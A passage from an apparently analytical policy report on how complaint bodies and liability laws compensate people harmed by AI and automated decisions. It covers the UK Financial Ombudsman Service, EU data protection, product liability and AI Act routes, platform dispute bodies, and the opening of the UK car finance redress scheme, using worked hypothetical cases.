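Australia's equivalent agency, the Fair Work Ombudsman, gives some idea of what an established labour regulator can recover. Kelly (2026), in *Fair Work ramps up wage underpayment recovery blitz*, reports that it recovered more than A$450 million for 181,000 workers in 2025/26. About a tenth of this came from investigations the regulator started itself, even after it had nearly doubled their number in a year. The total is more than a thousand times the sums in the British agency's first publicised cases, but the comparison is hardly fair because those cases come from its first few months.

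The British agency's move into holiday and sick pay should take some of the simplest disputes away from the tribunals. An inspector can usually check from records whether an employer paid for a week's holiday, and can do so for a whole workforce at once. Slaughter wants the agency to take on more rights that are similarly clear-cut, and the waitress's claim for missing hours might eventually qualify. The most likely complaints about software that ranks staff are unfair dismissal and discrimination. These usually depend on an employer's reasons, so workers who bring them will still need a tribunal.

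## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service: how a free complaints body performs

British workers with good claims may give up because of the cost, the wait or an employer that never pays. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up 25 years ago, removes most of these obstacles for customers of banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms. It also takes complaints from small businesses, and it has stronger powers than most ombudsmen. Its record shows roughly how well complaints can work when claiming is free and the defendant can usually pay, though nobody knows how many of its cases involve AI.

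### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly flags Marta as a criminal and freezes her account for three weeks. She cannot pay the balance on a flat she is about to rent, so she loses her £900 deposit. She must first complain to the bank, which has up to eight weeks to reply. If the bank rejects her complaint or does not answer in time, she can take it to the ombudsman service, normally within six months of the bank's final reply. She fills in an online form and does not need a lawyer.

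An investigator collects evidence from both sides and sends them an initial assessment. The service can require the bank to hand over its records, so Marta does not have to work out why the software picked her. If either side disagrees with the assessment, an ombudsman reviews the case and makes a final decision. The service decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. Marta could therefore win even if the bank had broken no law, for example because it ignored documents she sent on the first day.

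If Marta accepts the final decision, the bank must comply. If she rejects it, she gets nothing from the service but can still sue. The limit on awards was £445,000 in 2025/26 for complaints about recent events, so it would not affect her.

Most ombudsmen, particularly those that deal with complaints about government, cannot make binding decisions. They make recommendations, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman does in Australia, and rely on the organisation to agree. Organisations often agree. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that in 2025 EU institutions followed the European Ombudsman's proposed solutions in 89% of cases and its suggestions at the end of inquiries in 78%. But an institution that refuses, perhaps because agreeing would be expensive, can leave the complainant with nothing.

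A bank that ignored Marta's award would face a court order, as an employer does after a tribunal ruling. It would also risk losing its permission to trade from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Few restaurants depend on a regulator in this way. If an authorised firm has failed, a separate fund may pay its customers. The ombudsman's awards are therefore probably much more likely to be paid than those of employment tribunals, but the service's published standards cover only quality, speed, cost and customers' experience, not whether awards are paid.

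### Who pays for a free service

For 2026/27 the Financial Ombudsman Service is raising £86 million from firms through a compulsory levy and charging them £680 per case. A firm's first three cases in a year are free, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*.

This makes small claims much more worthwhile. Suppose Marta has a 30% chance of winning £900 and spends eight hours on her complaint, with her time valued at £15 an hour. Her expected award is 0.3 × £900 = £270 and her time is worth £120, which leaves £150. Nadia had twice the chance of winning the same sum but would have been left with only £62.

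The service spent an average of £1,175 on each case it resolved in 2025/26, more than Marta lost. The bank usually pays the case fee even if it wins, so offering her £400 at the start would cost it less than successfully defending the case. This gives some bargaining power to people with small claims, but also to people with bad claims, which helps to explain why firms dislike the fee.

### Faster decisions, fewer upheld complaints

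The table combines the Financial Ombudsman Service's results for 2024/25, those in its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, and its figures for April to June 2026.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 305,700 | 214,600 | 53,600 |
| Upheld in the consumer's favour | 34% | 30% | 26% |
| Closed within three months | 42% | 46% | 51% |
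| Brought by professional representatives | about half | 18% | 3% |

At the end of March 2026, 157,990 cases were waiting, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The service could not progress 92,956 of them until courts or regulators had settled legal questions. Clearing the other 65,034 at the previous year's pace, with no new cases, would take about three and a half months:

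**65,034 cases ÷ 224,261 resolved per year ≈ 0.29 years**

The same calculation for single claims at the employment tribunals gave nearly three years. The comparison makes the ombudsman service look a little better than it is, because the 224,261 includes cases that people withdrew or abandoned.

Most people who complain to a financial firm never take their complaint to the service. Jones (2026), in *Financial services complaints creep up by 0.9%*, reports FCA data showing that firms received 3.72 million complaints in 2025, about 17 for every one that reached the ombudsman in the financial year 2025/26. Many of the other customers will have got what they wanted from the firm. Some probably did not know about the service, although firms must mention it in their final reply. Only 54% of the public has heard of it.

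The uphold rate also varies a lot between products. *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that the consumer group Which? found a rate above 50% for home insurers. Marta's chances would depend much more on how the service usually treats complaints about frozen accounts than on the 30% average.

### One scandal can fill the queue

In 2018/19 the Financial Ombudsman Service received 388,392 complaints, largely because banks had mis-sold payment protection insurance. The 2024/25 peak came mainly from complaints about unaffordable lending, which more than doubled to 71,685, and about motor finance commission, which rose from 12,604 to 73,328. In the motor finance cases, lenders had paid car dealers commission that customers often did not know about. New commission complaints fell once the FCA paused firms' handling of them and began planning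 an industry-wide redress scheme, from 14,400 in the last three months of 2024 to 400 in the same period of 2025.

A lender's faulty AI model could cause a similar surge if it wronged thousands of customers and one of them found out why. The service decides cases one at a time, so each customer would need to file a complaint, and the legal question might delay all of them.

Motor finance complaints have also lowered the uphold rate. The service has been closing cases without upholding them where the commission was clearly not unfair, for example because the customer paid no interest. Excluding motor finance, the rate in April to June 2026 was 30%, compared with 26% overall.

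### What the 2025 fee for representatives did

Claims management companies and law firms complain on behalf of customers in return for up to 30% of any award. They brought about half of the complaints in 2024/25, twice their share the year before. The service upheld 27% of represented complaints and 37% of those that consumers brought themselves. Representatives withdrew or abandoned almost half of their lending cases, so investigators spent time on complaints that nobody was pursuing.

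Since April 2025 representatives have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. The service credits £175 if the consumer wins, as Financial Planning Today's *FOS fees and levies to rise for first time in 3 years* explains, so a win costs the representative £75. At the 27% uphold rate, the average charge would be:

**0.27 × £75 + 0.73 × £250 ≈ £203**

A representative taking 30% of awards would cover that cost only if the average award was above about £2,500. Even for a strong claim with a 60% chance of success, the award would need to exceed about £800, before staff costs. The fee therefore discourages small claims as well as weak ones.

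Lending complaints fell by about two-thirds in the first year, and the share of all complaints withdrawn or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. However, representatives brought about 101,500 fewer cases, while people without one brought only about 10,500 more. Most of the missing cases concerned motor finance or lending. Many probably had little chance of success, but some must have belonged to people with good complaints who would not pursue them alone. In *Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) Annual Plans and Budget 2026/27 Consultation*, the consumer group Which? asked the service to monitor the effect on vulnerable people. The share of complainants recorded as vulnerable rose from 10% to 25% in 2025/26, but the service had also trained its staff to identify them better, which may explain part of the rise.

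The uphold rate has stayed around 30%, even excluding motor finance, although the departure of most representatives might have been expected to raise it towards the 37% for consumers who complained directly. The ombudsman may still be deciding older cases brought by representatives. New rules also make banks repay more victims of payment fraud, which would take some of the strongest complaints away from the ombudsman. Or people may be bringing weaker complaints on their own, perhaps encouraged by a chatbot. The published rates don't separate these causes.

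### Very few complaints about firms' AI

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in consumer finance, that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI. It also cited a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about three-quarters of UK firms were using AI. A month later Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, wrote in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that the number of complaints remained low.

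Perhaps AI had done customers little harm. Firms use some AI to route queries or gauge how angry a customer is, and a mistake in those tasks may delay the customer by only a few days. A firm can be among the three-quarters that use AI without using it to refuse loans.

Customers may also not know they were harmed. A customer whose premium rises because of a faulty model sees only a higher price, and a refused borrower may get a letter much like Nadia's. The service can't look for these people because it acts only on complaints. It also warned the review that firms' systems for sorting complaints, if rigid or opaque, might filter out complex cases and vulnerable customers.

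Customers also tend to complain about what happened to them, not what caused it. Marta would say that the bank froze her account, and the service would record a complaint about a current account. In 2025/26 it received 32,900 complaints about current accounts, 25,000 about unaffordable lending and roughly 14,000 about declined insurance claims. If AI mistakes caused even 2% of these 72,000 complaints, there would be about 1,400 AI cases a year, hardly any of them labelled as such.

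The 2% figure is invented, but some mislabelling is almost certain. The low number of AI complaints is therefore weak evidence of little harm, since it may mostly reflect what customers know.

Marta could still get her £900 if her complaint were mislabelled, because the service can uphold it whatever froze the account. Mislabelling would still matter for the bank's other customers, because investigators might not notice that 300 complaints came from the same fault. The service publishes its final decisions, unlike the first-tier tribunal that heard the Robodebt cases, and it tells regulators about firms that fail to learn from them. But nobody can learn from these decisions that a model is faulty if they don't mention the model.

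The service asked the FCA to require firms to explain clearly, to both the customer and the ombudsman, how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wanted customers to know that they can request human review and a plain-English explanation. These measures would help investigators identify AI cases. They would do less for customers who have no reason to request an explanation, unless firms had to send one with every refusal.

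A Bill introduced in May 2026 could make some of these complaints harder to win. The service would have to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as the rules intended. The Bill would also bar most complaints after ten years, which could shut out people who discover a fault late. Separately, Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reports that the service is gaining powers to dismiss certain cases and adding a registration stage meant to keep incomplete complaints from reaching investigators.

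### Bad advice from a general chatbot

Suppose Marta asks a general chatbot whether to move her pension, follows its answer and loses £20,000. If an authorised adviser had given her the same bad advice, she could have complained to the ombudsman for free. The ombudsman does not cover advice from unregulated AI platforms, so she would probably have to sue the chatbot's developer, which may be abroad and may have told users not to rely on the chatbot for financial advice. Citizens Advice, a British charity, has reported problems with people getting financial advice from AI.

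Legal advice has the same gap. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, clients of regulated law firms have an established complaints process, but people who use an AI legal tool directly may have none.

The service's remit can expand, and since 15 July 2026 it has included buy-now-pay-later loans. Adding general-purpose chatbots would be harder because the service depends on fees from firms that a regulator already supervises.

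### AI-written complaints

Customers' use of AI has grown faster than complaints about it. From a small early sample, the service estimated in its February submission that AI was likely to have contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. This figure covers only replies, not all complaints. People who reply are probably more likely to be unhappy with the assessment, which gives them a good reason to ask a chatbot for help.

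The service says AI can help people organise their evidence or overcome a language barrier, and that clear submissions speed cases up. But it has received long, incoherent submissions that cite non-existent laws and past decisions. Heavy use of AI has made some complainants less willing to compromise, so more cases go on to an ombudsman for a final decision. Some professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages, which would take a caseworker most of a working day to read at two minutes a page.

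The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, has studied the subject more closely. It commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults and reviewed 200 of its own files (Rose 2026, *LeO*). Of those files, 51% showed signs of AI, such as too much bold text or legal references that nobody could substantiate. These signs also occur in human writing and would be absent when people used AI carefully, so the true share could be higher or lower.

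Chatbots may not simply increase the number of complaints. In the survey, 47% of people who had used AI to help decide whether to complain said it had influenced them not to, and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. By my calculation, these percentages are based on at most about 260 respondents, since 22% of the sample had made or considered a complaint and 54% of those had used AI. Nobody checked whether the advice was right. Talking someone out of a hopeless complaint helps them, but if a chatbot wrongly tells Marta that banks can freeze accounts as they please, and she gives up, she loses £900.

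### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Several complaints bodies have reported sharp rises since 2025, and some mention AI. The figures come from the Law Society of Ireland, Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026), and CILEx Regulation's *Complaints on the rise*.

| Body | Rise in complaints | What else may explain it |
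|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 54% in 2025 | The office itself names AI as only part of the cause |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | 23% in the first quarter of 2026, year on year | Financial pressure and poor customer support |
| The Property Ombudsman (UK) | Over 50% in the first half of 2026, compared with 2024 | Housing reform and greater awareness of rights |
| Legal Ombudsman | 37% in 2025/26 | A surge in complaints about house purchases and sales |

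The European Ombudsman has the clearest link to AI, because its office says that chatbots have been suggesting it to people who want help with the EU administration. Many of these people seem to have brought complaints outside its mandate. The office received about 1,200 more complaints than in 2024 but opened only about 80 more inquiries, and it has set up an AI taskforce partly to reduce such complaints.

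The Australian authority told Capital Brief that AI-written complaints can slow it down with generic text and legal arguments that do not apply in Australia. But *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that when the authority explained the surge in October, it pointed to customers' finances and firms' poor support. At the Legal Ombudsman, conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes, accounted for 73% of the increase in accepted complaints. AI should have raised complaints about divorce and wills too, so the main cause was probably something particular to conveyancing. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* reports that two regulators of lawyers had seen similar rises and could not explain them either.

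For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies through freedom of information requests. The figures rose at most of them, but none seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI. Rosenbaum calls the evidence linking AI to the rise "circumstantial and anecdotal", though he would be surprised if there were no link. He also cites an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to the federal consumer finance bureau. That figure doesn't measure how many of these people would have complained without AI.

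The Financial Ombudsman Service's complaint numbers are just as hard to interpret. Complaints fell by 30% in 2025/26 because of the new fee and the pause on motor finance, while more consumers were using AI. They have risen since. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) gives a total of 110,500 for the half-year, which implies about 56,900 for July to September, 23% more than in the same months of 2025. The service had forecast 199,000 for the whole of 2026/27, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026), and is on course to exceed that by about a tenth. It now expects 273,100 in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026). AI may be contributing to the rise, but fraud, car insurance and travel disruption from the conflict in the Middle East have also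 added cases.

Chatbots do not seem to have caused a general rise in complaints to financial firms, where such a rise should have appeared first. Jones reports that firms received between 1.7 and 2.0 million complaints every half-year from 2021 to the end of 2025. In the last of these half-years, insurance complaints rose by 10%, while complaints about banking and credit cards fell. So far, AI may have had more effect on what people do after a firm rejects their complaint than on whether they complain at all.

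There is little sign yet that AI-written complaints have slowed the Financial Ombudsman Service overall. It closed a larger share of cases within three months in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier, although it also had thousands fewer cases from representatives, which may have hidden some of the extra work. On balance, making it easier to complain seems worth the extra work here, because an investigator can skim a bad submission but can't help someone who never complains.

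The people who most need that help are not always the ones getting it. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, 70% of under-35s who had made or considered a complaint had used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* found that users were more likely to be male and employed. Carey reports in *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants* that the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils and care providers, has put an AI assistant for complainants on its website. People who find the website therefore don't have to choose a chatbot themselves.

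## The European Union: data protection complaints and new product liability rules

Customers of British banks can take most complaints to a single free ombudsman, but people harmed by AI in the European Union have to choose between several laws depending on the kind of harm, as two hypothetical cases show.

Leïla applies to a bank in Lyon for a €6,000 loan. The bank's scoring software lowers her score because of her postcode, which in her city closely correlates with ethnic origin, and the bank refuses. She borrows elsewhere and pays €480 more in interest. In March 2027, Jonas, who lives in Munich and has diabetes, buys a newly launched app from an American company to calculate his insulin doses. A faulty update makes the app recommend too much insulin, and he faints on his bicycle and breaks his wrist. He loses €2,800 in wages and a €700 bicycle.

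| Route | Leïla's refused loan | Jonas's injury | Can it bring the victim money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 | Yes, but duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028 | No |
| Data protection complaint | Yes | Unlikely to fit | No |
| Data protection damages claim | Yes | Unlikely to fit | Yes |
| Product liability claim | No | Yes | Yes |
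| Discrimination claim under national law | Yes | No | Yes |

### The AI Act's complaint right

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who believes that a firm has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product rules. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the person who complained has no right to a decision on their case or to any money. Unlike New York's hiring law, the Act clearly allows the authority to investigate without a complaint.

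For now, Leïla would struggle to name a duty under the AI Act that the bank has broken. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for a listed group of high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, adds that AI in regulated products got a further 12 months and that the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force. Leïla could therefore complain today about a practice that the Act bans outright, but those bans do not cover biased credit scoring.

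Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on one of the listed systems significantly harms them. The firm that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article is not in the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that it owes no explanation until the rules for those systems start. Lawmakers did postpone the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, so many people will not know that one was used.

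Leïla can instead rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Her case had been before that court for about three years.

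### How data protection complaints perform

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so it offers the longest record of how an EU complaint right works in practice, though most of the cases do not involve AI. Anyone can complain free of charge to a national data protection authority. If the authority does not report on progress or an outcome within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court.

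The European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR put the number of complaints at more than 100,000 a year. The median time from receipt to closure ranged from about one month to 12, depending on the country. Authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion, in roughly five and a half years:

**6,680 fines ÷ (100,000 complaints × 5.5 years) ≈ 1.2%**

The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, reached nearly the same figure in January 2025, calculating that 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb blames the authorities' reluctance to enforce the law, and cites its survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, in which 74% thought an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company.

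Authorities can also order a company to change its practices or reprimand it. German authorities issued 3,261 decisions that included a corrective measure in 2022 and received about 32,300 complaints, or roughly one decision for every ten complaints. The French authority issued 331 such decisions in 2024, including 87 fines and other sanctions, and received 17,772 complaints, or about one decision for every 54 complaints. These ratios are rough because some decisions came from inspections the authorities started themselves and others from complaints made in earlier years.

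The authorities reply that formal decisions leave out much of their work. By the Commission's count, they had settled more than 20,000 complaints amicably, for example when a company deleted someone's data. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published interviews with staff from authorities in all 27 member states. Many said their authorities had too few staff and so many complaints, some trivial, that they had little time for investigations of their own.

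This reply is partly convincing. A low rate of fines does not prove that complaints fail, since a complainant who gets her data corrected has the redress she wanted and would have received nothing from a fine. But a file can be closed without redress, and the published totals do not show how many complainants got what they asked for. The interviews also suggest that complaints can crowd out the investigations most likely to help people who never complain.

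Delays are longest when a company operates across borders. The authority in the country where the company has its main EU base leads the case, and for many American technology firms that country is Ireland. Other authorities can object to its draft decision, and a joint board settles the disagreement. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram. The Irish authority announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and fined Meta, which owns both platforms, €390 million.

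A 2025 regulation is meant to speed up such cases. From April 2027 the lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and a simpler procedure will have a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common requirements for a valid complaint. noyb thinks the new procedure is too complicated to work well. The regulation does not give authorities more staff, so they might meet the deadlines by spending less time on purely national complaints such as Leïla's.

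### What courts award for data breaches of law

Article 82 of the GDPR allows people to sue for compensation, including for distress. In the leading case, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate from social and demographic data which political parties people favoured, and a man it linked to a far-right party claimed €1,000 for his upset. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them, although the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The company is then liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

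Awards for distress or loss of control over data tend to be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user whose only harm from a data leak was losing control of his data. In January 2025 the EU's General Court, applying a parallel law for EU institutions, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a German man after a Commission website sent his IP address to Meta. Even if the €100 were guaranteed, someone who values their time at €15 an hour would lose out by spending seven hours on a claim.

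Leïla has a financial loss, so she could claim the full €480, but she would have to show that the bank would have lent to her if it had processed her data lawfully. The Court of Justice made one part of this easier in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The agency therefore cannot avoid responsibility just by saying that the bank made the decision. Still, with a 50% chance of winning and certain payment if she won, her claim would be worth €240, or 16 hours of her time.

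The Facebook leak affected about six million people in Germany, so a group claim covering all of them at €100 each would cost Meta €600 million. A German consumer organisation has brought a collective case over the leak. EU law requires every member state to let such organisations sue on behalf of groups, but countries may require each person to sign up, as applicants did in the Workday lawsuit.

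### Product liability, step by step

Jonas can use a stronger law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It replaces a 1985 directive that left lawyers arguing about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The new rules cover products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026, so they apply to Jonas's app, which the company launched in 2027. The old rules would normally have applied to an app that went on sale in 2025.

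**Product and damage.** Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or as an online service, unless it is free and open-source and developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Jonas can therefore claim his €2,800 in lost wages and the €700 bicycle. Under the old rules he would have had to bear the first €500 of the property damage. Whether he also gets money for pain depends on national law. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German bill allowed it.

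**Evidence.** Jonas has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A 2018 Commission evaluation found only about 800 claims under the old directive between 2000 and 2016. Just over half of the rejected claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. Under the new directive, Jonas first has to make his claim plausible, for example with the app's dose history and his blood sugar readings. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them, and it can order the company to present its records in a form he can understand.

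**Presumptions.** The court can also presume the defect or the cause, which means that the company has to disprove it.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| Cause | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
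| Defect, cause or both | Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

The last row should matter most for machine learning, because even with the records an expert may be unable to trace one bad recommendation to its origin. Jonas would still need to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with evidence that other users received the same excessive doses after the update. It is unclear how much proof courts will require. The consumer in a €700 dispute will not hire an expert, though an injury worth €50,000 might justify the cost.

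A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after it put the product on the market. The American company can't use this defence, because it controlled the update. It would also be liable if it had failed to supply an update needed for safety. But it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany and several other countries have kept this defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. The company can't use the app's terms to limit its liability, because the directive forbids it.

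If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Jonas can also claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, he can claim against a firm that warehouses and ships the product. EU medical device rules require foreign manufacturers to appoint a representative, so he should be able to find one. A user of a general chatbot on an American website may find nobody in Europe to sue. If Jonas can't identify any of these firms, he can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable itself if it does not answer within a month. Some online marketplaces fall under the same rule. Where several firms are liable, he can demand the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. People whose damage is covered therefore largely avoid the problem of support desks that blame each other.

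Jonas has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. British employment tribunals allow far less time. His right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after for injuries that are slow to appear.

**Insolvency.** If the liable firms are insolvent or have disappeared, member states may compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without using public money. Because the directive requires neither such a scheme nor that manufacturers carry insurance, Jonas could win on every point above and still receive nothing.

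### What happens when a country is late

Directives take effect through national laws, and all 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Januschewsky noted on 4 December that the Austrian government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

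In a country that is late in adopting the directive into national law, a victim normally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but the wording of a statute from the 1980s may not allow it. The victim could sue the state for its delay, but that would mean a second lawsuit against a different defendant.

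Courts in different countries may not treat people alike, even if those countries passed their laws on time. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect, which may conflict with a directive meant to set the same rules everywhere. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's would not.

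### Why Leïla is left out

The product liability directive does not cover Leïla's €480 financial loss because it did not result from an injury, damaged property or lost data. She could claim under the directive only if the refusal had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, and even then she would have to show that the software was unsafe. The same limit affects people who let AI agents spend their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent, and the directive would not change this.

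In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, that might have helped her. It dealt only with the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's proven fault had caused the system's output. Leïla would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

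In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Business groups had objected to another layer of rules on top of the AI Act and the product liability directive, and the Commission was by then trying to cut regulation to help European firms compete. The announcement came within a day of a Paris speech in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through the European Parliament, wanted to keep it.

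The debate has resumed since AI agents began causing incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian socialist MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that the parliament's centrist groups were split over bringing such rules back.

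Leïla's best remaining option is probably a discrimination claim in a French court. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once the claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. But she has seen only her own refusal, and she would need to know how the software scored people from other postcodes. The bank or its supplier holds those records. A right to disclosure would have helped her more than the presumption about cause.

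### Dispute bodies for online platforms

Social media companies also rely heavily on AI to remove posts and suspend accounts, and the Digital Services Act requires them to offer an internal complaint system. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. No other complaint right covered so far has corrected decisions on this scale. Appealing usually takes a few clicks, and the platform can restore a post without paying anyone.

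Users who lose a complaint to a platform can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The service is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the costs. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users contested an average of 82 million decisions a year with the platforms, so the centre received about three disputes for every 10,000 internal complaints. The centre says platforms do too little to tell users that it exists.

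The centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, and users won 88% of the 10,285 cases it decided. But in 7,378 of these, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, and the centre decided for the user by default. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The difference was greatest for account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned only 35% of those. A user who wins by default gets a decision that isn't based on the facts of her case, and she often doesn't get her account back.

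The dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but may refuse to carry them out. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, give the best figures on what happens next, from a German body called User Rights, where Eder and Russo work:

| Platform | Cases handled as the body recommended | Cases in which the user got what she wanted |
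|---|---|---|
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | about 13% | below 7% |

The first column is higher because it includes cases in which the body agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The second is closer to an overall compensation rate for people who complained, although the redress is a restored account or a deleted post, and a creator who lost a month's income is not compensated for that loss. Users with equally good cases therefore get very different results depending on the company.

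Other counts show Meta complying more often. According to RTÉ, Meta had carried out around half of the Appeals Centre's decisions against it by August 2025, or about 100 cases, but this covers only the cases in which Meta had responded. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) shows that by then the centre had made more than 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them. Courthouse News concluded from such early figures that platforms often follow the rulings. Later evidence suggests lower compliance. Three civil society groups that report hate speech won 68% of the more than 1,000 disputes in which the centre reviewed the content, but the centre knows of only a handful in which a platform then acted.

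Platforms may have innocent reasons for some of their failures to cooperate. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not hand over users' data without an agreement that complied with the GDPR. It has since signed one and begun to send content. Eder and colleagues also mention technical faults and platforms' difficulty finding their own records. Those problems explain why a platform doesn't send a post for review, but not why it ignores a decision made after the review. When the Commission supervises the largest companies, it can consider their record on these decisions, which puts pressure on them without the user having to complain again.

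## Redress ordered by regulators: UK car finance and US refunds

The Commission can press a platform to restore accounts, but it doesn't get users any money. Some regulators can make firms pay everyone they harmed, including people who never complained. The regulator examines a sample of the firm's files to find the breach. It then orders the firm to search its records for affected customers, contact them, calculate what it owes each one under a set formula, and pay. Customers don't have to notice or prove the harm, but they may still have to reply to a letter.

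The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has ordered a scheme of this kind for British car loans. Car dealers rather than AI set the interest rates at issue, but borrowers could not see how the dealer had set their rate, just as Nadia could not see her score.

### A commission the customer couldn't see

A dealer who sells a car on finance usually arranges the loan, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Until a ban in January 2021, many lenders used discretionary commission arrangements, which let dealers earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. The FCA's consultation paper *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2025) estimates that about 61% of car finance agreements between April 2007 and the ban included such an arrangement.

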